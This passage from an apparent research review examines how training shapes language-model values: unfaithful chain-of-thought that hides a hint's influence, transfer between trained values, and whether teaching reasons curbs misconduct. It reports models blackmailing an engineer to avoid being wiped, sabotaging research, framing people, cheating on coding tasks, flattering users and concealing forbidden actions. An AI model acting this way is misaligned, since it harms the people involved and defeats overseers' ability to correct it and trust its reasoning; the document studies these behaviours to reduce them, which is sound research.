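- **Sufficiency:** someone who reads only the reasoning can tell what the answer will be.
- **Completeness:** once we know the reasoning, the prompt adds almost nothing that helps to predict the answer.
- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning changes the answer.

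One study added hints to difficult science questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in its reasoning in 89.4% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, as judged by four language models. The DeepSeek model's reasoning therefore omitted the hint's influence almost half the time. A value predictor could similarly base its answer on a person's country while its reasoning discusses only the person's beliefs.

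To find out whether the reasoning matters, a tester has to interfere with it:

| Intervention | Example | Expected result if the answer depends on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a step | Change "she sees parenthood as private" to "she sees parenthood as a public matter" | The answer moves toward accepting the duty |
| Cut the reasoning short | Remove everything after the first step and ask for the answer | The answer changes or becomes less certain |
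| Replace it | Insert reasoning written for a different person | The answer follows the inserted reasoning |
| Change the fact it cites | Tell the model that she sees parenthood as a public matter, and let it reason again | The reasoning and the answer both change |

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), researchers corrupt one step of the reasoning, delete everything after it, and check whether the final answer changes. Repeating this at different positions can show where the reasoning has the most influence. They use tasks such as matching brackets and arithmetic, where a corrupted step is clearly wrong. Steps about values are less clear-cut, and a model may ignore an edited step just because it contradicts the profile.

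Changing the cited fact avoids that contradiction. *Position* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which the tester changes whatever was given as decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether the new answer fits the stated rule. For survey predictions, the tester would also change facts absent from the reasoning. If those changes affect the answer more, the stated reason is probably not the main one.

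Cutting a model off from its reasoning can give misleading results. Jia and colleagues did this at the moment of answering and measured how much the answers shifted. They expected a larger shift for Qwen, the model that was more open about the hints, but its shift was smaller, possibly because a model can work out an answer without the text and still describe its reasons accurately. Measures of how sensitive the answer was to small changes in the reasoning did rank the two models as expected, but two models are too few to validate any measure.

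Training can also make the reasoning more informative. Jia and colleagues changed reinforcement learning in several ways, including preventing the answer from drawing directly on the prompt during model updates. After these changes, the models' shortcuts were more visible in their reasoning. Zhu and colleagues could try this with DVMap.

Even perfectly faithful reasoning would show only that the model follows a causal chain, not that the chain is true. A model may actually base its answer on the belief that environmentalists see parenthood as a private matter, even if that belief is false.

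### An invented population with known rules

With real people, we rarely know the correct causal graph, and the model may have read about them. A tester who invents a population avoids both problems. The design could look like this:

1. Invent a village with three disputes that have no familiar answer: whether the river or the harbour takes precedence, whether a household's store is private, and whether a household owes its guests food.
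2. Write two sets of rules with the same numbers as the diagrams above. In one version of the village, siding with the river leads people to see the store as private, which leads them to reject the duty to guests. In the other, the view of the store causes both of the other views.
3. Give the model survey answers from one version, along with reports of experiments on each single link. Leave out any experiment that connects the river directly to the guests.
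4. Tell the model that a lottery has changed some villagers' view of the river, and ask how many will now reject the duty to guests.

The survey answers are the same in both versions, so the model has to combine the experiments to get both right. The table shows the predicted share who reject the duty, first for villagers assigned to the river and then for those assigned to the harbour.

| | Chain | Common cause |
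|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 65% and 45% | 55% and 55% |
| Model that follows the correlation | 65% and 45% | 65% and 45% |
| Model that ignores the river | 55% and 55% | 55% and 55% |

The tester can then alter one rule by swapping the 80% and 30%, so that seeing the store as private now makes villagers more likely to accept the duty to guests. The correct answers for the chain become 45% and 65%. A model that represents the chain should reverse its prediction after learning about that one change. Repeating the test with other topics, wordings and numbers would show whether a correct reversal was a coincidence.

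Several published studies have used parts of this design. Degli Esposti (2026), in *Calibrating the Instrument*, invented an Italian town, Montelago, with 120 residents, each with a hidden score for trust in the town council. The model, DeepSeek, saw only a demographic profile and a short life story for each resident. When it answered as these residents, the trust it stated correlated with the hidden scores at about 0.9, so it could infer an attitude from a profile and a story.

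Degli Esposti then showed each resident seven conditions in separate runs. At the lowest randomness setting, bad news about the water supply lowered trust by 1.65 points on a ten-point scale, good news raised it by 0.16, and an unrelated notice about a festival lowered it by 0.07. But a message meant to be mildly positive lowered trust by 0.51. Degli Esposti concluded that the message was flawed because it promised only "technical evaluations" and no timetable. A rewritten version raised trust by 0.11.

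This explanation is plausible, but Degli Esposti chose it after seeing the result and revised the expected order of the messages to match. With the original order, the agreement was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Montelago has known attitudes but no written rule for how a message changes them, so the design could not show whether the message or the model was wrong. It also has no rules for how one value changes another.

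Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, wrote the complete answer key first, for 5.6 million simulated sessions in which people decide who should receive scarce aid. The trained model recovered the planted ranking of moral criteria exactly but only partly recovered the hidden groups of people. However, it is a small statistical model with 23,550 parameters, not a language model. Garg and colleagues had a language model write survey answers under interventions on five hidden factors, but used the answers to test their own causal-discovery method.

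Two other studies try to prevent models from relying on prior knowledge. *Reading the Room* (2026) uses 48 arbitrary norms, such as writing more than 400 words, that are unlikely to appear in any training text. A model has to infer them from how a community reacts. *CUPID* (2025) uses invented users whose preferences a model can't guess from common sense. A tester could use either approach to choose the villagers' values, but would still have to add the causal links between those values.

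A good result in the village would show that a model can follow a causal chain when it has the necessary evidence, but not that it does so for real people, about whom it already has plenty of correlations to rely on. *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* (2026) makes a similar distinction for models trained on synthetic preferences. The models reproduced those preferences well on new comparisons, but the paper separately tests whether the preferences carry over to unseen survey items, whether people's own answers show the same pattern, and whether the models agree with people.

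## Does training on one value carry over to other values?

Training a model's own conduct toward one value, such as honesty, may also change how it acts when other values are at stake.

Training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour more broadly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models also misbehaved on tasks unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) interpret such findings as a sign that the training selects a harmful persona, which then shapes behaviour in many areas. If so, training on a good value might improve other values in the same way.

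### Training toward one value at a time

Liu and colleagues ran the first large-scale test of whether training on one value carries over to others. They took their values from Anthropic's constitution, starting with a list of 211 principles and keeping those that describe a clear trait, show up in a single exchange, and have an opposite that a model will act out. The last condition excludes principles about the most extreme dangers, because models refuse to write the bad examples. After removing near-duplicates, they had 66 values, including giving honest feedback on creative work, not preaching, and refusing to help people get around constitutional limits on power.

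Preference training used existing collections of response pairs, which had enough material for only 49 of the values. Training four models separately on each of these values, by both preference training and supervised fine-tuning, produced 392 trained copies. The models came from the Olmo and Qwen families and had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Both methods used examples of good conduct, without explanations of why a value matters.

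The researchers measured conduct with ConflictScope, which Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*. It generates situations in which acting on one value conflicts with acting on another. In one, a gardener has read contradictory advice about pruning roses before a frost and demands a clear yes or no. One possible action is to confidently recommend light pruning and say there is no need to consult local experts. A model that prioritizes acknowledging uncertainty would presumably not choose this action.

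After quality checks, 11,188 scenarios remained, covering all 66 values with about 340 scenarios per value. A language model judged how closely each response followed a given value. The adherence score for that value, between 0 and 1, is the average of these judgments over all scenarios involving it.

Let a be a copy's adherence to some value before training and a′ its adherence afterwards. The transfer score is

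(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if adherence rises

(a′ − a) / a if adherence falls

Suppose training on caution raises adherence to honesty from 0.60 to 0.70. The score is 0.10 / 0.40 = +0.25, because the model has closed a quarter of the gap to perfect adherence. If adherence instead falls to 0.45, the score is −0.15 / 0.60 = −0.25, because the model has lost a quarter of the adherence it had.

ConflictScope originally used the first formula for both cases, which exaggerates some losses. A fall from 0.95 to 0.60 scores −7 under the first formula and −0.37 under the second. The change has little effect on which transfers rank as strong or weak.

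### How far the effects spread

Training worked on the targeted value, with average scores from 0.26 to 0.42 across the eight combinations of model and method, but it also changed other values. For Qwen-3-8B with preference training, the average score was 0.33 on the trained value, and other values changed by an average of 0.18, ignoring direction. Adherence changed by 17 points on the trained value and 10 points on the others. With 340 scenarios per value, chance alone would produce an average change of about three points at most.

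Training on one value carries over to others, but some of the effects are harmful. In the worst case, training on one value reduced this model's adherence to another by 79%.

Liu and colleagues put the scores into a grid, with a row for each trained value and a column for each tested one. Different models trained with the same method produced very similar grids, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.94. Correlations between the two methods were only 0.58 to 0.69. The researchers see the overall similarity as evidence that different models organise values in much the same way. However, all four models learned from the same examples, so quirks in those examples could also have produced similar grids. If the preferred responses for "not preaching" happened to be short, every model would have learned to be brief.

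### Why descriptions fail to predict transfer

To test whether these effects can be predicted before training, Liu and colleagues checked how well several measures of how similar two values are ranked the transfer scores.

The simplest measure, the embedding distance between short descriptions of the values, was almost useless for predicting transfer, with a correlation of 0.05. The best measures used activations, the patterns of activity inside a model, and reached 0.45. One of these compares persona vectors. To compute a value's persona vector, the researchers have the model write responses that support the value and responses that oppose it, then subtract the average activations for the second group from those for the first. If the vectors for two values point in similar directions, training on one value tends to strengthen the other.

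No similarity measure could correlate with transfer above about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect caution more than training on caution affects honesty. That ceiling corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6 between transfer in the two directions. Activations therefore give useful but incomplete predictions of transfer. *may research note* (2026) reports a weaker correlation of about 0.32 for persona vectors in an earlier pilot study with nine prohibitions.

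In another experiment, similarity in activations also predicted models' behavior better than similarity between descriptions did. Liu and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen-3-8B on each of 64 sets of six values. They then inserted a response that violated the model's values into a conversation and had the user say "Tell me more". Models returned to their trained values more often when those values had similar persona vectors (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' descriptions had no clear relationship with how often models returned to them (0.12).

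These results count against the idea that training on one value affects another because their names or descriptions share words. But the models learned from responses to users, and those responses may share surface features that the descriptions don't. For example, training a model to avoid padding might also make it drop warnings, which would make it look less cautious.

One of the other measures supports this distinction. An ordinary text embedding predicted transfer much better when the researchers used it on the supporting and opposing responses instead of the descriptions, though still less well than activations did. This could be because the responses reveal what a value means in practice or because they reveal shared habits of style, and the correlation doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

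### What value conflicts may distort

A scenario with two conflicting values shows which one the model favors. This is useful because almost any model will be honest when honesty doesn't conflict with another value. But in these scenarios, a model that favors one value more often will usually favor another less often.

If the two adherence scores in a scenario always add up to 1, as a choice between two actions suggests, the average across all scenarios and values is 0.5 whatever the model does. A model that became more honest, kinder and more careful at once would show no overall improvement, because these values are scored against each other. The design can show how training changes a model's priorities, but it could miss the general improvement that the persona explanation predicts.

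The trained value and the tested one rarely compete directly, because each value has up to 65 opponents and any one of them appears in only about 1.5% of its scenarios. Indirect competition could matter more. Several of the 66 values favour giving people substantive help with little hedging. Training on one of these may strengthen the others, and so weaken every value that often competes with them.

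The same language model, Qwen-3.6-27B, wrote the scenarios, judged the responses, labelled the preference pairs and generated the data for supervised fine-tuning. If it applies an unusual standard of honesty, that standard would affect both the training data and the test. Having people judge a sample of the responses would help check for this.

### Predicting changes from the training data

In *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026) tried to predict changes in values from a whole training dataset, without training anything. They found that text embeddings worked "surprisingly well", which seems to contradict the correlation of 0.05.

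The researchers compare each training response with an alternative, which is the rejected response in preference training and what the model would have written by itself in supervised fine-tuning. The difference between the two responses' embeddings shows the direction the example pushes the model. The researchers then measure how well this direction fits each of 265 values, represented by example responses, and average over the dataset. They compare the predicted ranking of changes with the actual ranking from a test of 43,960 user queries, each involving a choice between two values.

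| What the text embedding represents | Study | Does it predict changes in values? |
|---|---|---|
| Short descriptions of the values | Liu and colleagues | Barely (0.05) |
| Responses that support or oppose each value | Liu and colleagues | Much better, but less well than activations |
| Training responses, compared with example responses for each value | Sun and colleagues | Often, for broad datasets |

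The two studies mostly agree. Embeddings of descriptions fail, while embeddings of actual responses contain useful information. One study predicts how training on a single value affects other values, and the other predicts what a mixed dataset teaches. They do seem to disagree about supervised fine-tuning, where Sun and colleagues found that text embeddings worked better than activations. The reason is unclear because Sun and colleagues used a different embedding model and a different test of values.

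Training on buggy code made a model give less weight to some values related to safety. Text embeddings also failed to predict this change, because the text contained only ordinary programming requests. The model's activations predicted it moderately well, so how the model itself represents the examples matters, at least for narrow data.

The effect of a dataset also depends on the model's existing values. Sun and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a set of 16,000 pairs, so that the data favoured safety. The model's values changed more than they had with the original pairs, even though the differences between the responses were the same size. This model was easier to push toward safety than away from it.

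Changes in how often models refuse requests could account for much of the success of both methods. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, an earlier study of one Olmo model by the same researchers, predicted changes during preference training with a correlation of 0.74, but most of the change came from the model refusing fewer requests. If a test treats refusal as the right response for many values, a model that refuses less will appear to have changed all of them. Sun and colleagues therefore built a second test without refusals. On that test, changes in values were still related to refusal, though less strongly, and the researchers call their results "somewhat inconclusive".

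This problem may also affect the grid of transfer scores. The 66 values include helping with low-risk requests and not assuming bad intent, but also being cautious in unfamiliar situations and not enabling self-destructive behaviour. A single tendency to help or hold back would raise scores on some of these values and lower them on others. To find out how much of the transfer this tendency explains, a tester could measure each copy's refusal rate, remove its effect statistically, and see whether activations still predict the remaining changes.

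### Side effects of beneficial values

*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) examines what else changes when a model learns a value. The researchers chose 15 values, mostly positive, such as empathy, honesty and fairness, but also deception and violence for comparison. A language model labelled the values in four existing sets of preference data. For each value, the researchers kept the pairs in which only one response expressed it, and made that response the preferred one. The resulting datasets ranged from 637 pairs for violence to 66,509 for empathy.

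The researchers trained eight models of 8 to 13 billion parameters, some of them base models and others already trained as assistants, then had them respond to 6,360 prompts about political issues. For four of the models, the table gives the share of responses that expressed the target value, averaged over the 15 values. In the "prompt" conditions, the researchers also told the model to express the value.

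| Model | Neither | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 1.6% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 26.2% |
| OLMo-2, base | 1.9% | 1.6% | 5.4% | 18.7% |
| Mistral, assistant | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |
| OLMo-2, assistant | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |

For the assistants, training alone had very little effect, and nearly all of the increase came from the instruction. This matters because Arora and colleagues measured the side effects with both training and the instruction in place, and compared them with a model that had neither. They found three main effects:

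- Related values appeared together. Models trained for creativity also expressed innovation, and those trained for justice also expressed fairness.
- On 500 harmful requests, models refused more often after training for empathy, honesty or legality, and less often after training for violence or deception. Creativity lowered refusals even more than violence and deception did.
- Models trained for any of the values expressed more empathy and validated users more. The researchers see this as a risk, because it can make a model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree.

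Scores on mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed, so the models had not simply become worse at everything.

The instruction may have caused much of this, so the results are better evidence about models that are both trained and instructed to show a value than about training alone. The pairing of related values is also weak evidence that training on one value carries over to others. Fairness was not held out of the training, and a response that shows justice will often show fairness too, so the training probably rewarded both.

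The value labels on the training data add some uncertainty. People who checked samples of the training responses saw the intended value in 77% of them on average, but in only 38% of the empathy responses. Arora and colleagues suggest that people expect empathy from a chatbot and notice it only when it is unusually strong. Even so, a model trained on the "empathy" data may have learned a lot besides empathy.

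Training on one value can also weaken another that a model has already learned (negative transfer), even when most people would consider both values good. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) started with models trained to show compassion for animals. Further training on helpfulness lowered their compassion scores to 1.12 standard deviations below those of a model that had never received the compassion training. After further training on coding instead, the scores did not differ significantly from that model's. The helpfulness training may have lowered the scores by discouraging the models from raising animal welfare when nobody had asked about it.

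### Good conduct in one field

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI found a much more favourable pattern. They wrote realistic conversations that call for 15 beneficial traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and used reinforcement learning to reward good responses. These conversations made up 5% of the training data. They also trained a comparison model for the same amount on ordinary data only.

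The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 independent tests, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 tests and declined by a statistically significant amount on three. The tests included deception, cheating on tasks, and health advice.

In a stricter version, all the added conversations were about health. The model trained on them still beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests, with an average gain of 11.3 points. One test measures whether a model cheats when given impossible coding tasks. The score on that test rose from 0.14 to 0.40, where higher means less cheating. Shared subject matter can't explain this improvement, since the added conversations weren't about coding.

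This is strong evidence that good conduct can carry over from one field to another, but weaker evidence that one value carries over to another. The researchers held out fields and tests, and the training rewarded several traits together. If a model learned to be honest about medicine and was then honest about code, it would be applying the same value in a new field.

The results also don't contradict the losses Liu and colleagues found. Most of the OpenAI tests score each kind of behaviour separately, so a model can improve on all of them at once, which is nearly impossible when every scenario sets one value against another. A leave-one-out test could, for example, involve training a model on all the traits except those related to honesty, then checking whether it improves on the deception tests.

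## Does teaching reasons carry over further than teaching examples?

Liu and colleagues trained their models on examples of good conduct, without explaining why it was good. A model trained this way on hundreds of conversations in which an assistant refuses to read an employee's private emails could learn to respect privacy, to follow company rules, or simply to refuse requests that mention emails. All three fit the examples, but if the company's rules told the assistant to read the emails, only a model that had learned to follow company rules would do so.

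If the training text also explains that people need some part of their lives that nobody watches, the model has a reason to choose privacy. It could then protect medical records or location data, even if no example mentioned them. The hypothesis is that a model taught why a value matters will act well in more of the situations its examples never covered.

The effect of teaching reasons is hard to isolate because a text that gives reasons also says more about the subject and is often better written. Any improvement could come from the reasons, from better examples, or simply from reading about the subject.

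### Advising a user or facing the dilemma itself

Kutasov and colleagues tested the hypothesis on Claude Sonnet 4, using three fictional scenarios in which the model acts on its own and an unethical act would help it reach its goal. The three acts were blackmailing somebody, sabotaging research, and framing a person for a crime. In the blackmail scenario, the model reads in company emails that it is about to be wiped and that Kyle, who is in charge of wiping it, is having an affair. Before any extra training, the model took the unethical option 22% of the time across the three scenarios.

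The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an assistant behaves well. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an added instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted the instruction before training, so the model saw only the resulting responses. In these responses, the assistant still turned down the unethical option but discussed its values and obligations more. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

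In a third dataset, the user faces the dilemma. In one conversation, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a threshold, explains what could go wrong, and suggests ways to respond faster while people keep control of the riskier decisions. The assistant has no tools and no interests of its own at stake.

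| Training data | Size (tokens, or pieces of words) | Unethical option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| The AI's own dilemmas, good conduct | about 30 million | 15% |
| The AI's own dilemmas, more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | about 3 million | 19% |
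| Advice to users, full version | about 3 million | about 1% |

The drop from 15% to 3% is the study's best evidence for teaching reasons, because the dilemmas and the final choices were alike. Some datasets differed in size, but a partial repeat with 8,000 conversations in each gave similar results.

Even so, this doesn't compare reasons with no reasons, because the plainer dataset includes some reasons too. In one of its published responses, the assistant rejects sabotage because it "would compromise my integrity". The added instruction also encouraged openness and deference to people, and in the published example, the assistant documents the problem and looks for proper channels to raise it. The model may therefore have learned better ways to handle a dilemma as well as better reasons.

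The advice data worked about as well as 28 times as much data on the AI's own dilemmas. Most of the benefit depended on a final step in which Claude reread each response alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote it to fit better. Without this step, the rate was 19%, close to the untrained model's 22%, so training on ethically difficult situations alone did little. But the rewrite could change the advice, the explanation and the tone at once, so the result doesn't show which of these mattered.

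### Which training carried over to other tests?

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit for a wider range of misbehaviour, and the model trained on advice did best on its overall measure. Training on the AI's own dilemmas greatly improved behaviour in the three scenarios but did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. The researchers consider this kind of training risky because it makes a test less able to detect a problem without much reducing the problem itself.

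Reasons alone may not explain this result, because the larger set of AI dilemmas apparently included the fuller ethical reasoning too. The two datasets differ most clearly in the situations they cover. A model can handle a set of similar dilemmas with a narrow rule, such as never using compromising information found in emails. That rule wouldn't help it advise someone about a power grid or a copyright dispute, so training on the advice data may have taught it something more general. If so, the variety of situations matters as well as the reasons.

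Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas that the AI itself faces, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models differ in many other ways.

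The advice data included the tested value. To produce the conversations, the researchers gave a model a summary of the behaviour they were worried about, an AI's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. The model then listed relevant principles from the constitution and wrote scenarios to test them. Many of these scenarios presumably concern human oversight, as the power grid example does. The training left out the format of the test, in which the AI has tools and is itself threatened, but raised many of the same ethical questions. The result is therefore good evidence that a value can carry over from advice to action, but little evidence that one value carries over to another.

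Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the test scenarios, so the pretraining data, at least, could not have described them.

### Learning from documents about the constitution

Training can also give reasons without showing any conversations. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other documents that discuss the constitution, including some critical ones. They trained a model on these as if they were ordinary text, then gave it a small amount of general training as an assistant. They hoped that a model with a detailed picture of Claude's character would act in keeping with it even where no example had shown how.

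Training on a large set of documents and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The 65% is for a model with much less safety training than the one in the table, so the two sets of results aren't comparable. More text kept helping, up to about 350 million tokens.

The stories describe a character's decisions and inner life as well as its actions. Many show an AI having a difficult conversation with a user. Adding about 12,000 of these stories, which are not about blackmail, to the other documents reduced blackmail and other unethical choices by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers designed many of the stories to show good "mental health", such as setting boundaries and staying calm, but they accept that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

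One type of document addressed cross-value generalisation directly by claiming that AIs which follow the constitution in one respect also follow it in others, so that learning one part might lead a model to learn the rest. Documents that imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution more openly were more effective.

Across Kutasov and colleagues' experimental models, those that remembered more of the constitution also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less. They argue from this that the models did not just learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. But the models had read different amounts of text, and more text could improve memory and conduct separately. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Even Claude Opus 4.5 did this, so learning what Claude values is not quite the same as adopting those values.

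The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, whereas in *Helpfulness Hurts*, helpfulness training wore away compassion for animals. But the reinforcement learning here was an easier test because it rewarded harmless behaviour.

No major category was clearly held out, since the documents cover the whole constitution, including its section on being safe. The constitution doesn't directly mention the test scenarios, so the model had to apply general principles to new cases. A leave-one-out test would require removing a whole value, such as honesty, from both the constitution and the documents.

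### Is it enough to mention the subject?

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) includes a comparison that the constitution experiments lack. Midtraining is a stage between a model's original training on general text and its later training to reason or assist. In this stage, the researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose to behave well, and a second copy on the same number about AIs that choose to behave badly. A third copy had no midtraining.

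The documents, which included news articles, lectures, textbook chapters and film plots, explained why the AI avoided the alternative. All three copies then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. If the reasons for good conduct were what mattered, the first copy should have behaved best.

| Tests | Good-conduct documents against bad-conduct documents | Compared with no documents |
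|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about fictional AIs | Good-conduct documents did better | Good-conduct documents helped, bad-conduct ones harmed |
| Seven conversation tests | Similar on five, each better on one | Both did as well or better |
| Tests of AI agents | No significant difference on average | No significant difference on average |

The good-conduct documents had the expected effect only on the multiple-choice questions, some of which the original researchers had used to generate the documents. On the conversation tests, documents about bad AIs often helped as much as documents about good ones. In one of these tests, a version of the blackmail scenario, the good-conduct documents helped more, but both sets led to better results than no documents.

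OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents make AI misbehaviour more prominent to the model, which may then learn good conduct more efficiently during later training. It also says the documents may make models better at recognising tests. In either case, some of the benefit would come from reading about the subject rather than from the reasons for behaving well.

A document about a bad AI can also teach what good conduct is. One published example is a news feature about an AI that chooses not to report a security flaw. The feature discusses why the AI did so and what the choice means for future safety design, so a model could learn from it that staying silent was a failure. The comparison is therefore a better test of the difference between good and bad examples than of the effect of giving reasons. To isolate the effect of reasons, the researchers would need a third set of documents with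 the same good choices but no explanations.

The documents probably also covered much of what the tests measure. The multiple-choice questions deal with deception, seeking power and deliberately underperforming, among other things, and some of the agent tests check for secret rule-breaking and underperformance. Yet the documents made no clear difference to how the agents behaved. The agents failed to apply the same values in a new setting, which should be easier than inferring new ones.

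The amount of text doesn't explain why Anthropic's documents worked better, because OpenAI used about 340 million tokens. Anthropic's documents described the model's own intended character in detail, whereas OpenAI's were about assorted fictional AIs. The two companies also trained their models differently afterwards and used different tests. Anthropic did not try documents about badly behaved AIs, so some of its improvement could have come from training on text about AI, regardless of how the AIs in it behaved.

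The advice experiment gives a reason to doubt that this explains everything. The subject was present with or without the final rewrite, but the rate of unethical choices was 19% without the rewrite and about 1% with it. So what a response says about a dilemma can matter a great deal, at least when the model is trained to imitate the responses.

Some training also carried over without any added reasons. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of useless tools and more varied background instructions to conversations with harmful requests, leaving the users' messages unchanged. Reinforcement learning on this mixture still produced a small but significant improvement in the three scenarios, perhaps because the model learned that its usual standards also apply when it has tools.

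### How much carries over in practice?

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less optimistic about Anthropic's training, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment in an account of a team's research plans, not an experimental result, but it comes from the same company as Kutasov and colleagues' results, seven months after they reported them.

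The two accounts are compatible, because teaching reasons can work better than teaching examples and still leave many situations uncovered. Kutasov and colleagues found one such narrow effect themselves. In a version of the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so its good conduct depended partly on a word that had nothing to do with the ethics of the situation.

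Anthropic has used the newer methods on all its released models since Claude Opus 4.5, which never took the unethical option in the three scenarios. But Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have since attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. These incidents show that a perfect score on a few scenarios is a poor guide to behavior elsewhere. It is still unclear whether teaching reasons failed, because nobody knows how the same models would have behaved without it.

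It may also become harder to tell whether a model has learned the reasons. After the advice training, Sonnet 4 wrote in the blackmail scenario that using the affair would betray basic ethical principles, but this reasoning, like any written reasoning, may not have determined its choice. According to Lindsey, newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so researchers will increasingly have to examine a model's internal activity.
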